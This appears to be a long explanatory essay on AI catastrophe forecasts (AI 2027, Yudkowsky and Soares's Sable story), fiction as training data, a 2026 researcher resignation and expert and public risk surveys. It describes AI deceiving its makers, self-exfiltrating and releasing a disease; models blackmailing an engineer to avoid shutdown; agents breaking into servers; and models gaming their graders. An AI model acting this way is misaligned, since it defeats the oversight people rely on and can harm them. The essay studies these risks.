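Emily Bender called the "AI 2027" scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of the industry, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Both remarks appear in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), which summarizes a progress check from December 2026. Marcus is right that the scenario takes the form of fiction, but few works of fiction contain so many dated predictions.

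The date in the title caused confusion. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, which is different from expecting AI to get there by then. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, yet think the event will probably come after 2030. Lifland's own midpoint for the superhuman programmer was 2030. The authors added a note about this in November 2025, seven months after publication, but most readers had already taken the title as a prediction.

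The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Outcome | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months | AI Futures Project |
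| Leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic had nearly reached this by October | MIT Technology Review |
| US share prices rise 30% in 2026 | They did not | MIT Technology Review |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in 2026 | No such protest took place | MIT Technology Review |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable forecasts had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. An outside reader's *AI 2027 tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track that spring.

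The authors have since moved back towards their original date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's midpoint for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on this estimate, the speed-up had come five months earlier than in the story. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

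Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the delay will come afterwards, when AI has to master subjects in which data are hard to collect, and METR's estimate doesn't cover that later period. The estimate is also uncertain because METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, some of it based on staff members' guesses. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who thought AI had made them 20% faster were 19% slower. Even so, by late 2026 the forecast's critics could no longer cite slow technical progress as their main evidence.

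Most of the failed predictions are about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This matters for the endings of *AI 2027*, because a political decision separates them.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. They argue that nobody can control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one. In the middle of the book, they tell a story in which an invented company sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable realises that further training would change what it wants, hides this from its makers and copies itself to computers elsewhere. It acquires money, manipulates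 people into helping it and releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People then rely on AI to find treatments and give it more and more computing power. Eventually Sable becomes a superintelligence, and everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that events will happen this way. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far better opponent. You can be sure of losing, but you can't predict which moves will beat you unless you are as good as your opponent. On this view, the story illustrates the argument without supporting it.

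Reviewers were divided about the book. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes its view of superintelligence as "terrified (and some say terrifying)". Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on a very sudden jump in ability without properly defending it. Alexander was much more sympathetic to the argument but thought the story of Sable was more dramatic than it needed to be. He had worked on a rival scenario, but he had a point. Sable becomes dangerous after a single large advance by one company, while Agent-4, in his scenario, is the latest in a series of models whose faults people had noticed and patched.

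Yudkowsky and Soares chose a single machine with a name, an escape from the laboratory and a plague, all familiar from science fiction, although Sable does not hate people or need a robot army. They also narrate Sable's thoughts paragraph by paragraph, which makes it seem more like a person than their argument requires.

### Does a vivid story mislead?

Scharre's complaint about slick production applies to any detailed scenario. Each detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that even professional forecasters misjudge this. One group estimated the probability that Washington and Moscow would break off relations for any reason. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations would follow. The second group gave the higher probability,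 even though its scenario was only one way a break could happen. A reader who finds every step of a story reasonable may well think the ending probable, but a story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of coming true.

The comparison with chess is a partial answer, because a catastrophe could happen by any of several routes. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one leads there. But the routes in these stories aren't independent, because nearly all of them need an AI that is far more capable than people, has goals nobody intended and can't be stopped. If one of those conditions is unlikely, inventing more routes adds little to the overall chance. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and draw attention to steps that people had overlooked, but it can't show how likely the outcome is.

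*AI 2027* is the most defensible of the three because readers can compare its forecasts with events. But the forecasts that have come true concern things like revenue and programming, and they are very little evidence of whether a model like Agent-4 would turn against its makers. Readers impressed by the early chapters may still trust the later ones more than they should. Researchers have used films about killer robots to test how much stories of this kind change people's beliefs.

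### Stories as training data

A newer objection is that language models are trained on stories about rogue AI, among other text, and might learn to behave like the AIs in them. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional workplace to keep him from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that Anthropic's model Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) made the suspicion sound firmer than it was. If the objection is right, it applies to *AI 2027* and the story of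 Sable at least as much as to *The Terminator*, because the first two explain in detail how an AI might deceive the people testing it.

Kutasov and colleagues tried giving models better stories, generating about 12,000. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was written specifically about blackmail. The stories described what a well-behaved AI did and why, including how it handled criticism and stayed calm. Adding them to a set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. With a larger set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

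This is good evidence that fiction can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that bad fiction caused the blackmail. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, and the experiments did not include a model that had never seen science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories helped, and they suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models in a few situations, and they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas was more effective than training it on stories, and reduced the misbehaviour to about zero.

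### Commissioning different stories

The Future of Life Institute has also sponsored more cheerful fiction. Scientific American describes the institute's Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams imagine futures with friendly AI. In one entry a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute and Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation that works with television writers, set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder upsets the residents.

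Forecasters are also encouraging alternative scenarios. The *AI 2027* team promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best competing scenarios. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) refer readers who want to know what an international agreement on AI might look like to their group's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The writer Jasmine Sun interviewed Kokotajlo about using scenarios to find the truth and persuade people, then proposed a half-day workshop where amateurs could write their own.

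Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute argues that people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined. That is a sensible reason to pay for hopeful scripts, but they won't explain what worries the researchers. None of the contest entries that *Scientific American* describes is about a machine that does harm by following its instructions too well, as the broom does in Wiener's old fable.

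## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His warning about AI had no villain or plot, and it spread much further than earlier warnings from people leaving AI companies. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the alarm a hoax and denied that robots were about to march into American cities, which Coxon had never suggested.

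### The eleven months before

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

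The next warnings came from company employees. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes a letter full of poetry about a world "in peril". Sharma's work had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but few people outside the industry noticed his departure.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic, and by September they numbered more than 1,300.

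Pachocki went further in a blog post on Sunday 6 September, described in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He called the race towards recursive self-improvement risky, and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules for every company. He also argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which is a reason to keep building it. Two days later, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

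### The seven posts

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He worked on making models more capable, not on safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces all seven of his posts. Coxon expected that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that executives and senior researchers admit this fear in private but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press.

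His main worry was recursive self-improvement. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he told CNN the next evening that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. In his last post he asked other researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward, which is how the simulated gardener learned to wear its bucket. If a system trained this way also designs its successor, it may pass on a fault that nobody has found.

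Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, because the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements easier to imagine. He wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

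In the posts, Coxon doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, and he accuses nobody of a particular misdeed. He revealed his colleagues' beliefs but no other secrets. Axios' *Scoop* calls him a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure might later "skip steps in the oversight process".

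He didn't use fiction either, except to say in the same interview that models' ability to detect when someone is testing them, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also found the word "doom" rather silly.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied within 90 minutes. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

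Others joined in over the next two days. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there thought they were building something that could kill everyone. In 2021 he had tried to prove that most goals would give an AI a reason to stay switched on. Anna Wang of Anthropic ended her post with "Please look up!", presumably an allusion to *Don't Look Up*, the film Max Tegmark had recommended in 2023. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was.

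Coxon was mainly reporting a belief. These replies, from people who hold it, are strong evidence that the belief exists but weaker evidence that it is true. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out, Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. Some serious researchers put the probability far lower or close to zero.

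Coxon and Hubinger were also talking about different periods, Coxon about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years. If the risk were equal every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect the risk to come early, but he didn't say so. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro observes that Coxon wrote "could", and that people who repeat the warning as a date turn a possibility into a forecast. A forecast would need separate arguments that dangerous systems will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that nobody will survive.

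### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. That was about 25 times the 6.1 million views that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives for Jan Leike, who had much the same message when he left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". Lichtenberg gives about 1 million for Sharma. X counts repeated views by the same person, so Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, overstated the reach of Coxon's posts by writing that they had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

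One explanation is that insiders agreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that a resignation is one person's claim, but becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment research endorses it and attaches a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people admit a belief they had kept private once enough others have done so. The speed of Hubinger's reply fits this. But more than 1,100 insiders, some of them far more senior than Coxon, had signed a letter six weeks earlier without causing a similar reaction. If insiders' agreement was decisive in September, it was probably because "could kill all humans" is blunter and easier to repeat than "deliberately pacing".

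Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about the data centres that AI companies need. American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% feared higher electricity bills. In the first three months of the year, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People who already disliked the industry would have been more ready to believe alarming claims about it. The dates fit, but there are only a handful of warnings to compare, and much else had changed since 2024. For example, the attack on Hugging Face had given the public a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The July letter also fits this explanation poorly, since it came after both the attack and the change in opinion.

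A third explanation is that the alarm reinforced itself. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. In a related model, this can happen even among sensible people who judge a warning one after another and can see what the earlier ones decided. If the first two endorse it, a third person with a hunch against it has two opinions on one side and one on the other, and reasonably joins the majority. Everyone after that is in the same position, so endorsements after the second add no evidence. A cascade can start almost by accident, which would explain why near-identical posts did so differently. But this explanation is hard to test because the events of September can't be repeated.

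The early attention to Coxon's first post was partly planned. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. paddo takes this as a sign of an ordinary press embargo. This early publicity is unlikely to have produced 150 million views alone.

All of these explanations may be partly true, but only the first bears on whether Coxon was right, because a cascade spreads true and false warnings equally well. Hubinger and Marks evidently formed their views before the post became popular, so they were not just repeating what others said on X, although people who work in the same few companies influence each other.

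### A slowdown, but not a ban

Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, said he would soon introduce a bill, already in progress, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg found no such reaction to any of the earlier resignations or letters.

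Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay on Saturday 12 September calling for AI companies to develop the technology more slowly. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that his two reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, publicly agreed.

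In a CNN interview on 13 September, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. They agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making this decision, whereas Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Amodei was also asking for government oversight that would bind his own company, so paddo is too harsh in concluding that he gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. But people had reason to want more than another promise from Anthropic, because it had dropped a voluntary commitment earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes that commitment as a pledge to stop developing its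 models if it could not control their risks.

### "Robots will be marching into our Cities"

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes the best known, in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster". He described the hoax as the idea of AI conquering and ruining the planet, with robots "marching into our Cities" and "getting rid of us all!" The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was on stage. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he assured the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

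Coxon's seven posts don't mention robots. He listed hacking, research and acquiring power, none of which needs a body, and Amodei's swarm consisted of programs. Trump was right that both men feared a catastrophe, and "getting rid of us all" is a fair paraphrase of "kill us all". But neither man described marching robots, an image that most likely came from films. The image also made the warning much easier to dismiss, because people can look outside and see that no robots are coming, but they can't check that way whether an AI company understands the system it is training.

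Trump also argued that slowing down would hand the lead to China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The argument about China is a serious one, and it had made Hinton give up on a pause in 2023. The claim about guardrails seems inconsistent with Trump's remark that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, which suggests that some officials thought a model could be dangerous.

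### The charge of hype

Trump's adviser David Sacks suspected the alarm was a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, timed for the elections in November. Critics on the other side of politics suspected the companies of exaggerating the threat, a charge they had been making for years. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Columbia Journalism Review reported an early version of it, that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. By 2026 critics also suspected commercial motives, because fear might raise the companies' valuations and bring regulation that only the largest could afford to obey.

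The timing was suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing to follow. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the danger was being presented as especially urgent just as the companies were about to sell shares.

Coxon's finances don't fit the theory well. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their promised shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Forlini thinks this protects him from the charge of profiting, but Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if fear did raise the value of AI companies. Giving up the promised Anthropic shares is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he said. Drake Thomas,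 who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared, and that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may have meant it, but he was describing a hypothetical trade.

The market also did not behave as the theory predicts. American shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, since a slower industry would buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so this is only indirect evidence about them. Trump supplied another argument against the charge by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to criticise their business sense, but if the rules would bankrupt the companies, asking for them would be a poor way to sell shares. Trump was wrong about the bankruptcy if the rules would instead protect the companies from competitors.

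Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* answered the critics with its own reporting. Its journalists had talked for months to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. The journalists also admitted that outsiders could not validate warnings this vague. Even sincere fears can be mistaken, so knowing the insiders' motives would not show whether the danger is real.

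Ball makes a subtler version of the charge. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and by presenting its founders as men so clever that only they can understand what they have made. He accepts that they may now believe it themselves. This describes some of the publicity well, but it doesn't explain where the warning came from, because Turing, Wiener and Good gave theirs before anybody had an AI company to promote. The old stories also do little to help someone who wants to be believed, as Trump's robots showed.

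Ball is more convincing when he asks why so few journalists examined what a junior researcher could know. He quotes Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Someone who spends three years on pretraining research learns how quickly models improve and what colleagues say, but not how governments, armies and hospitals would cope with a hostile program. When Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god," when she could have asked how he had arrived at that view.

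In May, Bender had already dismissed the companies' warnings as a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in an interview quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also objects that today's tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction. This is probably true, but Coxon's warning doesn't depend on machines having feelings. On Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her guest Nathalie Maréchal said that Sanders had been persuaded that AI would become conscious and take over. Maréchal seems to have read a film into the warning, as Trump did. Sanders's September statement doesn't mention AI becoming conscious or taking over. He said that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future.

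### What would count as evidence

Some critics cared less about motive than about the lack of detail. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and asked for proof of specific, correctable negligence. Forlini agreed, and complained that he hadn't suggested any legislation or named a project to shut down. She overlooked the temporary ban in his sixth post, though he didn't say who would impose it or how long it would last. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggested that Coxon had been breathing the industry's fumes, an insult that does little to rebut the claim.

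Benthall was more precise about what Hubinger's statement left out. Analysts often calculate a risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In Hubinger's statement, E is clearly everyone alive, but H and V are given only as a product. A 10% chance of extinction might mean a 20% chance that AI escapes control and a 50% chance that humanity then dies out, or an 80% chance of escape and a 12.5% chance of extinction afterwards. In the first case the best protection is to stop the escape, and in the second it may be to prepare for one, but a legislator can't tell from the 10% figure alone which to fund.

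Benthall also asked what Marks could mean by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. Marks did not specify, but he probably meant a permanent loss of human control, the other kind of existential risk.

The computer scientist Cal Newport replied by trying to explain what the people at Anthropic were afraid of. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program running in a loop. It gives a language model its goal and current situation, prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, records what happened and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents without disaster. Newport writes that the ones that broke into other companies' computers also had hacking tools, a language model that would answer dangerous requests and almost no limits on the actions they could take, and that they ran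 for days without supervision while the program kept prompting the model for new ideas.

Newport compares giving such an agent hacking tools to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. The dog means no harm, so the image, like Wiener's enchanted broom, avoids the common mistake of assuming that a dangerous machine must be malicious. He proposes that companies stop developing this kind of agent. He thinks they would lose almost nothing, because customers are happy with the tamer ones.

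Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he rejects Coxon's main fear, but he still asks for something close to Coxon's ban. He seems to underestimate what companies would give up under it. They are racing to automate their own research, and for that they would need agents that work for days without supervision. His title is also unfair, because Hubinger was warning people about a danger he works to reduce, not threatening them, even though his employer creates that danger. Newport's anger is easier to understand than his wording. He was asking why anyone who believed the work had a 10% chance of killing everybody would continue it, and the answer "our competitors would do it anyway" had not satisfied Coxon either.

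### November

The alarm had not died down two months later. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the method of training AI on people's judgements, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (November 2026) reports his reasoning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This mechanism, which Coxon's posts had lacked, is the same as that of the gardener's bucket, but in far more capable systems. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he and others had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

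Trump had softened a little by then. In October he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, and in early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

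Amodei also became more specific in the second part of his essay, published in November. He asked for laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The closest to Coxon's request is the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, half of Christiano's three years would be gone before they took effect.

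## How far experts and the public differ, by the surveys

In a large 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers who answered a question about the public's concerns over AI's future risks said those concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Surveys also find that Americans expect less benefit from AI than experts do, and a larger share of the public seems to think AI will probably wipe out humanity. But when both groups estimate the chance of a smaller, more specific disaster, experts give a much higher figure.

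### What AI researchers expect

That survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), counted as an expert anyone who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or about 15%, responded. Such people know how AI systems work, but they have no special training in forecasting, and most don't work on safety.

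Each researcher asked directly about extinction saw one of three questions on the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

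The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is almost 17%. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more. So it is misleading to say that AI researchers think the risk is 5%, since few of them would agree on any single number.

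The last row also contains a mistake. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI of any kind, but the first can't be more likely because it is included in the second. Forecasters made the same error when they rated an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than a diplomatic break alone. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower answers. The researchers' figures are good evidence that many of them take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably measure how large it is.

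They are also out of date. The same researchers thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but within three years it was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The survey is still the usual measure of expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the first question in the table to 241 language models and compared their answers with the survey's. The survey's organisers ran it again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still described the results as coming soon.

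The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has more recent figures. It regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, a broader group than researchers who publish AI papers. In its May and June survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because they cover a less extreme event than extinction and leave out a loss of control in which few people die. Much of the disagreement about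 danger may be about how fast AI will progress, since an expert who came to expect rapid progress might raise their estimate fivefold without learning anything new about alignment.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but researchers seem to have become more cautious.

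### How wording changes the public's answer

At the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than four months earlier, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine *The Argument* said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since one asked about concern and the other about likelihood, rather than from a rise in fear over the summer.

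Other polls produced figures between these two. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar question from late 2024. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News in which YouGov asked about "destroying humanity". In another survey, archived online in March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general.

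| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
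| YouGov | By March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| MarketingProfs | Late 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| *The Argument* | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |

People can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. Someone who thought a plane had a 5% chance of crashing would be very concerned about boarding it, but would still think it would probably land safely. The 73% who are concerned about human survival could therefore agree with the median AI researcher of 2023 about how large the risk is.

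The two polls about likelihood are harder to reconcile. The later one has the lower figure, so growing alarm can't explain the difference. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of civilisation rather than the death of everyone, and registered voters differ somewhat from all adults. Polls also differ in how easily people can say they don't know. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and that up to a fifth of people choose it on some questions. Without that option, they would have to guess or skip the question.

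Even going by the lowest figure in the table, a larger share of the public than of researchers now seems to think AI is likely to cause extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people, only about one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a chance of 25% or more. So at most about one in ten thought such outcomes more likely than not, while 27% of voters called extinction likely. The comparison is rough, because the surveys are almost three years apart and some voters may have used "likely" to mean a serious possibility. But the voters' share is more than twice the researchers', and the share in the Yahoo News poll is about five times as high.

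### The same questions for both groups

Pew avoided most of these problems in a 2025 report by asking experts and the public the same questions. It surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, all living in the United States, who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In the expert group, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. When Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible effects of AI, the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did.

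The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows why it is too simple to conclude from these results that experts are more relaxed than the public. The panel includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table combines the institute's survey of risks with its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May.

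| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
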